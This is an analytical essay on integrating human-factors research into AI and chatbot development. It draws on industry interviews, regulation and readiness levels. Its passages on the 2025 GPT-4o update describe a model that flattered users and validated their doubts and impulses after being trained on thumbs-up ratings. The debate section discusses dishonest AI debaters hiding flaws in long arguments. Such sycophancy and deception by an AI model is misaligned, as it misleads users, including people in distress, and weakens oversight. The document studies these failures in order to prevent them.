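In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, and Google released its *People + AI Guidebook*. Microsoft's guidelines include making clear how well a system does its job and making its mistakes easy to correct. Such advice costs a product team almost nothing and reaches companies that would never hire a human-factors specialist.

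The specialists who write guidelines are absent when a team applies them. Amershi and colleagues had 49 designers check their guidelines against 20 existing products. This tested whether designers could understand and use the guidelines, but not whether people make fewer mistakes with a product that follows them. A team could follow the advice to show how well a system works by displaying its average accuracy, and users would still not know which answers were wrong. Interface guidelines also don't address raters' biases, which have already shaped the model by the time a designer starts work.

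### Specialists in teams and in shared groups

A human-factors specialist who sits in a development team hears about decisions before they are made. If the developers plan to show raters which reply the model prefers, the specialist can object right away. The National Academies cite a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues of successful machine-learning tools for clinicians. These tools grew out of repeated exchanges between developers and the staff who would use them. This is encouraging, but the exchanges were with users rather than human-factors specialists, and the study covered only successes, so we don't know how many failed projects worked the same way.

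A human-factors specialist working alone in a product team has no fellow specialist to criticise their experiments and reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet. Interviews in Sweden also found that having one specialist per team did not scale. In a shared group, a few specialists can work on many products and reuse their rating instructions and test tasks. The group can also deliver bad news more easily if it reports to someone other than the product manager. However, a team that first contacts the group a week before launch will not have time to fix the problems it finds.

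OpenAI's work with clinicians is the best-documented recent case of a shared pool of experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom worked on replies to users in distress. Some wrote ideal replies, and others analysed or rated the model's replies or advised on the general approach. OpenAI's staff defined the harms, measured them, had outside experts review the definitions, retrained the model and measured again. They also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which they used to train the model and track its behaviour.

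One aim was to stop the model from affirming delusional beliefs, a dangerous form of sycophancy. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The reductions were 52% for self-harm and suicide and 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The experts agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies, whereas two people who each labelled half of the replies undesirable at random would agree on about 50%. The standard for judging the model was therefore itself uncertain.

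The comparison cannot isolate what the clinicians contributed, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. It also measured the quality of the model's replies, not what users did after reading them. The experts were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, not human-factors researchers. The clinicians know what a suicidal person should hear. A human-factors researcher would also test whether a person in distress reads to the end of a long reply and finds the crisis line in it.

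Clinicians later helped to design part of the system. A request that looks harmless can mean something different after signs of distress earlier in a long conversation or in a previous one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that a model writes about such signs. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a note, how much of the past the note should cover and how long it should remain relevant. In long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%.

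Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that clinicians tested 6,924 conversations before the product's release, and that physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation had one response, about 28 were not rated safe and accurate. These ratings don't measure whether doctors using the product would notice such failures. A human-factors researcher could test this by showing busy doctors those 28 responses, mixed in with correct ones, and counting how many the doctors catch.

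Advisers have less influence than specialists who take part in the work. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, which is the closest of the three to human factors. Members had already helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents, but OpenAI kept responsibility for its decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a January 2026 meeting at which members unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode". The company had already told them it would go ahead. In March OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said it was still coming.

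CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Human-factors researchers who want the power to hold back a product that misleads its users need that power in writing, along with the test result that triggers it.

### Human-systems integration across the life cycle

Human-systems integration involves specialists at every stage and aims to get the best performance from people and equipment together at the lowest cost over the system's life. The US Department of Defense has adopted standards for it. In 2022, however, the National Academies' committee found that AI developers often did not follow the field's best practices and seldom analysed the context of use. It also found little guidance on testing people and AI together at the limits of the AI's abilities.

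According to the committee, this was because AI came mostly from research laboratories and from industries, such as cars and consumer apps, where the method was never standard practice. The committee wrote before ChatGPT appeared, so it did not survey today's companies. But the chatbot industry grew out of the same laboratories and consumer markets, and OpenAI began working with clinicians when its product already had an enormous number of users.

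Learned models also make the method harder to apply. Engineers traditionally write requirements for software that behaves the same way every time, which makes it fairly easy to check whether a requirement holds. A neural network can fail on an input that differs only slightly from its training data, and then a person has to take on work that nobody planned. The requirements therefore have to specify which inputs the model probably can't handle, how people will notice a failure and who will take over. Researchers can test these requirements by disturbing a simulated system, for example with a kind of case it has never seen, and recording how the people and the software recover.

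Much of the committee's advice is about the period after release. It advised developers to ask users for feedback after each software update, keep a record of strange behaviour and audit the model and its data regularly. The patterns a model has learned can stop holding as the world changes, which engineers call concept drift. The committee proposed that the US Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce, like the one it has for aircraft, to look after the data, check accuracy and decide when a model needs retraining.

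For research on people and AI working together, the committee wanted teams with four competences:

- **Computer science**, which it put at the core because computer scientists create the underlying technology.
- **Human factors engineering**, to study and design for the people who use the system.
- **Sociotechnical science**, the study of how technology interacts with jobs, organisations and rules.
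- **Systems engineering**, to turn goals into requirements and fit the parts together.

The mix of competences a team needs depends on the question. The list of four is expert judgment, and the committee called for research into how to make these teams work. It blamed the shortage of such teams on researchers working separately in their own fields and on the lack of programmes that train people in more than one field. The four competences don't include knowledge of the users' trade. The committee expects teams to get that through field observation and interviews, but a medical project needs clinicians who have a say in the decisions, as those in OpenAI's network partly did.

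Managers can track progress with human readiness levels, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published as a standard in 2021. They run from 1 to 9 and mirror the technology readiness levels that engineers use for hardware and software. At levels 1 to 3, specialists gather scientific findings about the people involved, develop concepts and set requirements. At levels 4 to 6, they test parts of the design, then prototypes, then a mature design in realistic simulations. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in the real setting, and level 8 requires approval of the finished system on the same kind of evidence. A system reaches level 9 when people use it successfully and someone keeps monitoring their performance.

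A human readiness level is most useful when it is lower than the technical one. The technology of the eye-disease system that failed in Thai clinics looked nearly ready, but its human readiness can't have been above 6, because no trial had shown that it worked in a clinic. According to a study of that failure cited by the committee, no rule or custom requires an AI system to pass such a trial. Readiness levels suit equipment that stays the same once it is finished, but a language model may change every few weeks. After each update, the system should therefore return to whatever level the evidence for the new version supports.

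### Joint experiments

Some questions about human judgment come up before there is a product to test. Irving and Askell (2019), who both worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers planned to train advanced AI on human judgments without knowing how good those judgments would be. Most safety researchers had a background in machine learning, which does not teach how to run experiments on people. Because the models of the time were also too weak to take part in the relevant conversations, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI's part so that social scientists could start at once.

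Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a training method in which two AI models argue for different answers and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The models learn to win, so the method works only if the judge tends to find the true argument the most convincing. A judge who can follow a good rebuttal may reach answers they could not have found alone, but one with strong confirmation bias may accept bad evidence for a favoured view, and the models then learn to supply it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects a judge's errors above some threshold of ability and amplifies them below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

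Researchers would test this by replacing both models with people, one honest and one lying, and seeing who wins once both have practised. Irving and Askell set nine conditions for a good task. The researchers must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but neither should be able to prove the whole case within the time limit. The judge needs some facts to check. The liar should have no tells that an AI would lack, such as a nervous voice. There must also be enough questions and people for statistical analysis. Ideally, the task would provoke a known bias and resemble real work.

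Their informal trials show how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and the one pixel each revealed at the end. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could ruin the game by asking each player to list details for 15 seconds, because people find it hard to lie that fast. In a debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson chose the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert.

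Irving and Askell worried most that such experiments would make an unsafe method look safe. Someone who knows enough physics to debate it may be a poor liar, while a trained model may lie very well. Their conditions for a task also conflict, because real moral disputes are the most interesting tasks but seldom have an agreed answer.

OpenAI followed up the proposal in late 2019, when a team there ran debates between people and kept changing the rules as it found ways for the dishonest side to win, such as staying vague. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a flaw, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the flaw.

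In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, as Irving and Askell had planned. Human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% without the debate. Both studies tested reading comprehension, where the judge can check quotations from the story, and obfuscated arguments would do more damage where no such text exists. Researchers in machine learning and language processing led much of this work, so the method seems to have spread further than the collaboration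 with social scientists.

Models can now produce fluent arguments on almost any subject, so the original reason for having people play them no longer applies. Human control over the AI's part is still useful when researchers want to choose which errors participants face, as Beck's team did in the greenhouse-gas experiment.

Joint experiments can also follow a release. In *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being to a humanlike voice feature it demonstrated in May 2024. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on the study, and the lab's researchers came mainly from human-computer interaction. In their trial, published in 2025, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and dependence, but participants chose how much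 to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more.

### Outside requirements

Under every arrangement so far, a company can decline to act on what it learns. In 2025 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society sent the US government eleven recommendations that would remove some of that freedom. They also appear in the society's undated policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*.

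For safety-critical systems, the Society wants realistic tests showing that work with the AI is at least as safe as work without it, both when the AI performs well and when it fails. Systems that operate without human control, such as driverless cars, would need certification that they are at least as safe as an experienced, unimpaired person. Developers would have to train operators, retrain them after each update and share accident data with government agencies.

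Developers would also be liable for how their systems perform. The Society reasons that it is wrong to hold users accountable because they often do not understand a system's limits, especially when it fails. This would make the people who can change the design liable for harm from automation bias. But a developer does not control everything that causes the bias. If a hospital gives each pharmacist ten seconds per prescription, a court might reasonably hold the hospital responsible too.

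Some of the other recommendations would need care. Retraining users after every update is manageable for a cockpit system, but it would be impractical for a chatbot that changes every few weeks unless regulators required it only for changes that affect what users have to do. The Society also wants safety-critical AI to explain each recommendation, although many of the experiments above found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers. A law that required a particular feature could therefore make a mistake mandatory. Designers would be free to find what works if the law required a test result instead.

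Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide such systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may trust the output too much or without thinking, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Of these requirements, this comes closest to the independent judgment that catches errors best, provided that the second person doesn't simply read the first one's conclusion.

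Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of this bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that providers are the right target, because the bias occurs in the organisations that use the systems, and its causes include motivation and working conditions as well as design. A different article requires those organisations to assign competent overseers but does not mention the bias. The duty to enable awareness is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which is unknown in many cases.

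Awareness is a weak goal. The pilots in the simulator shut down a healthy engine even though they knew that one message was not enough. A provider might also satisfy a lenient regulator by putting a warning in the manual. A requirement like the one for the hospital pharmacists, with planted errors and a pass mark, would be easier to enforce and closer to the law's aim. The testers would also know the right answers, because they would choose the errors.

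None of this applies yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and migration among the fields Annex III covers. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

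One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are unfinished. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what Article 14 means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The delay gives human-factors researchers time to supply tests that a standard could cite.

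Developers of medical AI can't be sure which rules they will face in 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the 2026 agreement kept such devices under the Act's high-risk rules. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that a separate reform of medical-device law could still remove them from those rules. The association represents testing companies, which earn money from certification.

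### A medical assistant from specification to monitoring

A hypothetical project shows how the arrangements could fit together. A company is building an assistant for a group of clinics that receive 2,000 written messages a week from patients. About 60 are urgent, meaning a nurse should recognise the problem within an hour. The assistant labels each message as urgent or not, and nurses decide what to do.

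| Stage (readiness level) | Who does what | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (1–3) | Human-factors researchers observe nurses; clinicians define "urgent"; systems engineers write requirements | Clinics' medical director |
| Training (4) | Nurses label messages; human-factors researchers design the rating task; developers train the model | Head of the AI team |
| Simulation (5–6) | Human-factors researchers test nurses with prototypes; developers supply realistic model errors | Human-factors lead |
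| Clinic trial (7) | Nurses use the assistant; doctors check every message independently | Human-factors lead or clinical safety officer |
| Release (8) | Systems engineers assemble the evidence; both leads sign | Either lead, the medical director or a regulator |
| Monitoring (9) | Human-factors researchers track nurses' corrections; developers track the model's errors | Clinical safety officer |

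**Specification.** The researchers find that nurses answer messages between phone calls, in the order the screen shows them. The assistant would move messages it labels urgent to the top, so a nurse might not open an emergency wrongly labelled non-urgent until the evening. By then it would be too late, even if the nurse recognised the emergency immediately. The systems engineers therefore write a requirement that covers time as well as accuracy. A sociotechnical specialist checks who covers lunch breaks and whether the clinics reward nurses for clearing messages quickly.

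During training, nurses label the urgency of patients' messages without seeing the model's suggestion. Developers then test whether the model rates messages as less urgent when patients play down their symptoms, by adding "it's probably just heartburn" to messages about chest pain. If the remark lowers the model's rating, the human-factors researchers check whether similar remarks also swayed the nurses who labelled the training data.

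**Simulation.** Without the assistant, nurses recognise 90% of urgent messages within the hour, or 54 of 60 a week. The assistant labels 95% of urgent messages correctly, and nurses recognise 99% of those in time. It mislabels the other 5%, three a week, and nurses recognise only 40% of those in time. With the assistant, the total is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 96%, or nearly 58 messages a week. The product manager wants to go ahead.

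But nurses without the assistant recognised 70% of the same mislabelled messages in time. Under the specification, which follows the Society's recommendation, the assistant must not make care less safe when it is wrong, so the human-factors lead stops the project. In the redesigned version, nurses skim all new messages every half hour before they see any labels. They reach 75% of the mislabelled messages in time, which raises the total to 97.8%, or about one more message a week.

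The product manager has a serious objection to delaying the release. If the redesign takes six weeks, the clinics lose the first version's gain of 3.6 messages a week, almost 22 in all, and the better version would take about 21 weeks to make up the loss. The delay is worthwhile if the clinics will use the assistant for years and nobody would have fixed it after release. If the company could reliably make the change within a few weeks of release, waiting would do more harm than good. The two sides will not settle this calmly with a launch date approaching, so the company should agree on the rule before anyone sees the results. Here only the medical director, not the product manager, can overrule the human-factors lead, and must give the reasons in writing.

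**Clinic trial and release.** Volunteers in the simulation knew they were being studied. In the trial, nurses handle real messages on ordinary days, while doctors separately read every message so that a missed emergency does not harm a patient. Both leads then sign the release or refuse. If the law treats the assistant as a medical device that needs outside certification, the certifying body can also refuse, and Article 14 would apply from August 2028 under the current timetable.

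**Monitoring.** Mislabelled urgent messages are so rare that a doctor who checked 100 non-urgent labels a week would find one about every six weeks. So the researchers plant ten invented messages with wrong labels each week, and the software reveals each one after the nurse has dealt with it. The chance that nurses miss 16 or more of the 40 messages planted in a month is less than 3% if they still catch 75% of them, but about 92% if that rate has fallen to 50%. If they miss 16 in a month, the clinical safety officer switches off the labels until the team finds the cause, which could as easily be understaffing as a fault in the model. When the developers update the model, the team repeats the clinic trial with planted errors taken from the new version.

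## Obstacles to bringing human-factors knowledge into model development

The company in that example employs a human-factors lead who joins at the start, has weeks to run simulations and can stop the release. Human-factors specialists in the car industry describe being in a much weaker position. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of what goes wrong when human-factors specialists and AI developers work on the same project.

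### What specialists in the car industry report

For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked on automated vehicles at Swedish companies such as Volvo, Zenuity, Veoneer and Autoliv. Five were human-factors experts, four were engineers and one was both. Eight had more than ten years' experience. The interviewees kept bringing up agile development, in which small teams plan and deliver work in short cycles called sprints, although the researchers had not planned to ask about it.

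Most respondents reported that human-factors experts had little or no direct contact with the developers of the driving software. One expert could reach the developers only through their group leader. Another spent a lot of time walking around the company to find people. The experts mainly influenced displays and controls, and had much less say in how the car drove. A language-model company would repeat this division if it asked specialists to improve the chat window but never showed them the instructions for raters.

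Agile teams have to discover for themselves what they need to know, which is difficult if nobody on the team can recognise a human-factors problem. One company tried placing an expert on displays and controls in every team, but it did not have enough experts. The alternative was a shared group of experts, whom teams could more easily overlook.

The professions also lacked a common language. One safety engineer was not sure what colleagues meant by human-factors requirements. An expert gave the example of requiring that a car never surprise other road users. A tester cannot pass or fail a car on that requirement until someone defines "surprise". Software teams run many of their tests automatically after each change, but the interviewees thought human-factors tests were not yet formal enough to run this way.

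Muhammad and colleagues found the interviewees through their own industry contacts, and they caution that the results may not apply to other countries or industries. AI laboratories probably have fewer human-factors specialists than carmakers, which have employed them for decades, and less reason to listen to them, since carmakers have to satisfy safety regulators. But a chatbot company can test a change on thousands of users in a day, while a carmaker needs test drivers and a track. The problems of staffing and vocabulary therefore probably apply to AI laboratories more than the cost of experiments does.

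### Teams that build products on language models

The closest evidence from the AI industry comes from *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build language-model products. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to large corporations. Most worked by sending requests to another company's model through an API, so they could change the model's instructions, the documents it drew on and the interface, but not its training. The interviews therefore describe product teams rather than the laboratories that train models.

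Designers and product managers at one company had a similar language problem with the AI engineers. They were discussing users' experience while the engineers were discussing something else. The group settled on measuring "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents supported an answer, because people objected to it least. An interviewee at another company had found many academic evaluation frameworks but none that anyone had tested in a product, so the team built its own.

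Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team showed a chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers took the complaint seriously but could not tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona or reply length. Scores could be just as hard to act on. When an interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product over a bad groundedness score, nobody answered.

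Large companies have similar trouble. In a Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues, cited by Van der Maden and colleagues and based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, only 36.3% reported having proper evaluation mechanisms. Two smaller interview studies hint that development teams may lack human-factors specialists. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) interviewed eight people and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) interviewed five. The professions they list include data scientists, engineers and product managers but not human-factors specialists, though samples this small could easily have missed them.

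All of this is self-reported, and van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through professional networks may have favoured people who already cared about evaluation. Teams that have given up on evaluation could be worse off than those sampled.

### Slow studies and frequent updates

A careful user study can take weeks to recruit for, run and analyse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If an eight-week study began when one update was released, developers would have about two weeks to act on the findings before the next. Late findings are easy to dismiss, and one of van der Maden's interviewees described the usual response as "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later".

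Some of a study's findings go out of date faster than others. The errors a model makes can change with each version, but people's tendency to believe a confident wrong answer probably changes more slowly. Researchers can study that tendency in depth and use a short test to check each new version of the model.

Suppose a company keeps a panel of users who normally catch 80% of planted errors. After each update, 50 of them review some ordinary answers and one planted error each, and the company investigates if 35 or fewer catch the error. If the true catch rate has dropped to 60%, this test will trigger an investigation about 95% of the time. If the rate hasn't changed, it will do so about 6% of the time. The test would detect a drop to 75% only a quarter of the time, but pooling results from ten updates would usually reveal a lasting drop of that size.

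The panel, the software and the scoring rules must be ready before the update. Muhammad and colleagues recommend standard set-ups for human-factors experiments for this reason. One of van der Maden's interviewees advised building the evaluation tools before the product's features, so that the team benefits from them throughout.

### Who owns the requirement

Hiring more specialists would help, but somebody also has to be responsible for using what they know. In *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues asked 13 people from 12 car companies and suppliers about eight propositions. None disagreed that clear ownership of human-factors requirements helps a company include them in its products, although some were neutral.

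The interviewees agreed less on whether the owner needs to hold a critical role, such as product owner, the person who sets a development team's priorities. One company had hired someone who spent half their time as product owner and half on user experience, and helped the team specify requirements. Two interviewees rejected the idea. One argued that a company cannot leave human factors to a separate group, because everybody may have an opinion on it. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that a company could do both, by spreading basic knowledge widely and making sure that decision-makers can draw on it.

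Human-factors knowledge can fail to reach engineers even when they are interested in it. At one company, the developers wanted human-factors requirements, but the designers did not take part in the planning meetings where they could have supplied them. Specialists add to the problem when they deliver a report after the team has planned its next three months.

The researchers invited 39 people to get these 13, all of whom knew about human factors and might overrate its importance. They gave opinions about what works, and nobody compared the resulting cars. Still, the proposal would take little effort to try. At an AI lab, the head of post-training could be responsible for a requirement that the model not become more sycophantic, and a human-factors specialist could be responsible for the test. Separating these roles matters because whoever is responsible for the launch date has a reason to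 interpret a doubtful result generously.

### One model and many contexts of use

Human-factors researchers start from the context of use, but a general-purpose model has no single context of use. Google's trial of an eye-disease system in Thailand shows how much context can matter even for a product with only one purpose.

MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's system could detect signs of disease with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes. In an earlier test on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, it missed fewer cases than human graders.

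But every image in that test was clear enough to grade. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Google had designed it to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. If a system rejects 20% of images and grades 90% of the rest correctly, it gives an immediate correct answer for only 72% of all images. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each picture, and one nurse complained that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

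Google's researchers learned this by visiting 11 clinics regularly over eight months, as Beede (2020) describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. As a result, the team had eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone made an unnecessary journey, a change that did not require a better model. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, recommend doing such fieldwork alongside trials of accuracy, before a system is in widespread use.

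The National Academies' description of the system as unusable in these clinics is too harsh. Beede's team also met a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and found the tool a great help. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial with 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that more than 200,000 patients have been screened worldwide. Ignoring the context wasted patients' time and worried them needlessly, but it did not make the product fail. However, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in The Lancet Digital Health, notes that slow connections, camera problems and missing electronic records still had no validated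 solutions.

Beede's team knew which clinics to visit, but a chatbot's developer cannot visit everywhere people ask it questions. The gap between test and use can be just as wide for chatbots. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers used them, the results were worse than with a Google search because of how the volunteers asked their questions. A worried person may leave out the most important fact, which a test question would usually include.

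Developers can still choose a manageable number of contexts, starting with those where mistakes are common or do serious harm. They can also divide the work with the companies that build on their models. The developer would test for problems that arise almost everywhere, such as the model agreeing with a user who is wrong. A company that sells a tool for writing clinical reports would test it with doctors and report the failures to the developer. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that the companies that know the context usually can't change the model's training. Their reports would help only if the developer had agreed to act on them.

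The way people use a system can also change without any redesign. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model's deeply personal advice more dangerous. Soon afterward, it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for such advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not made this use a priority.

### What approval hides

Mitchell and colleagues observe that when companies judge agents by completed tasks and users' approval, they treat human oversight as a separate matter. Biased users approve readily, so a product that encourages their bias can look like an improvement.

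OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best-documented example. It began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

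According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a release, experienced staff spend time talking to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers thought the new version's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

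The other evidence was favourable. The model did well on most tests with fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' impressions, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An invented example shows how an A/B test can mislead. The old version of a chatbot gets 85 of 100 answers right. Users approve of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which makes 68 + 6 = 74 approvals. The new version is more flattering and gets only 80 right, but users approve of 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which makes 68 + 12 = 80 approvals. Approval rises by six points while accuracy falls by five. To notice the problem, the developer would have to measure approval of wrong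 answers separately, which requires some questions with known answers.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. These volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so a human-factors researcher would also recruit people who resemble the users most at risk and record what they do after following the model's advice.

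In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could catch flattery that users tire of, but users can also stay satisfied with a bad adviser. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that users of the AI model Claude gave favourable ratings to real conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system.

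User ratings are still worth collecting because they can correct developers' ideas about what people want. One of van der Maden's interviewees described a user test in which the software did something unexpected. The engineers considered it a bug, but the user was delighted because the software had done what they wanted. Ratings are much less useful for finding mistakes that people have not noticed.

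A human-factors specialist might not have prevented the release, because OpenAI already had experts with doubts and overruled them. The specialist might have helped by measuring the behavior that seemed "slightly off". The test described earlier, which compares a model's answers with and without the user's mistaken hunch, could have provided that measurement. OpenAI would still have had to agree beforehand on how large an increase in sycophancy would stop the launch.

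Commercial pressure makes such an agreement harder to reach, since users often dislike designs that slow them down. Teams also compete for money inside their companies. One of van der Maden's interviewees explained that early in a project, user studies matter only as far as they help to win support for it. A team therefore has little reason to fund a study that might make its project look bad, even if the study would save the company from a bad release. A central budget for user studies would remove part of this conflict, because teams would no longer have to spend their own money on them.

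### Advice that developers can act on

One of the Swedish specialists kept what they called a "requirement bible" for the driver's displays and controls. It was a useful starting point, but nobody could apply all of it because the right choice depended on the context. General guidance on AI has the same weakness. "Prevent overreliance" is sound advice, but a developer can't tell from it what to change.

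The second study by Muhammad and colleagues includes an example of a more useful requirement. Oncoming lorries make passengers uncomfortable, so the car should move to the edge of its lane when it detects one. An engineer can build and test this without knowing any psychology. A comparable requirement for a language model could be that its accuracy must not fall by more than two percentage points when the user suggests a wrong answer.

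Specific requirements are hard to write early in development. One interviewee objected that in automated driving nobody can break a requirement down into specifics at the beginning, because they don't yet know what the sensors will be able to detect. Developers of language models often know even less about what the next version will do. They could decide at the start what outcome users should get and leave the detailed requirements open until they have a version to test.

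Van der Maden's team recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method that one interviewee borrowed from safety engineering. A team using it lists what must not happen, works out which hazards could lead to it, and turns each hazard into a requirement with its own test. Suppose the team wants to prevent a patient from stopping a medicine because a chatbot endorsed a mistaken fear about it. One hazard is that the chatbot agrees with whatever the patient says about side effects. The team could require the chatbot to explain the risk of stopping and tell the patient to speak to the prescriber first. Developers can test this with prompts that express such fears, and human-factors researchers can test whether patients who read the reply understand the risk. If a test fails, the team knows which requirement to work on.

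Van der Maden and colleagues also advise tracing a bad result to its cause by changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect. This can miss problems that arise only when changes are combined. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and by its account the changes in the GPT-4o update looked harmful only in combination. Testing every combination of four changes would take 16 versions. Developers could instead test the complete update and, if it fails, four more versions that each leave out one change. This would identify any change that the problem depends on, but it could miss a case where either of two changes is enough to cause it. A product team editing instructions might test five versions in an afternoon, but a laboratory may need another training run for each version.

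### Access to unreleased models

Human-factors researchers outside a company can usually study a model only after its release. They seldom see the instructions raters followed or the versions the company rejected. They may also have little time. For example, outside researchers had less than a week to measure how the sycophantic GPT-4o update affected users before OpenAI withdrew it.

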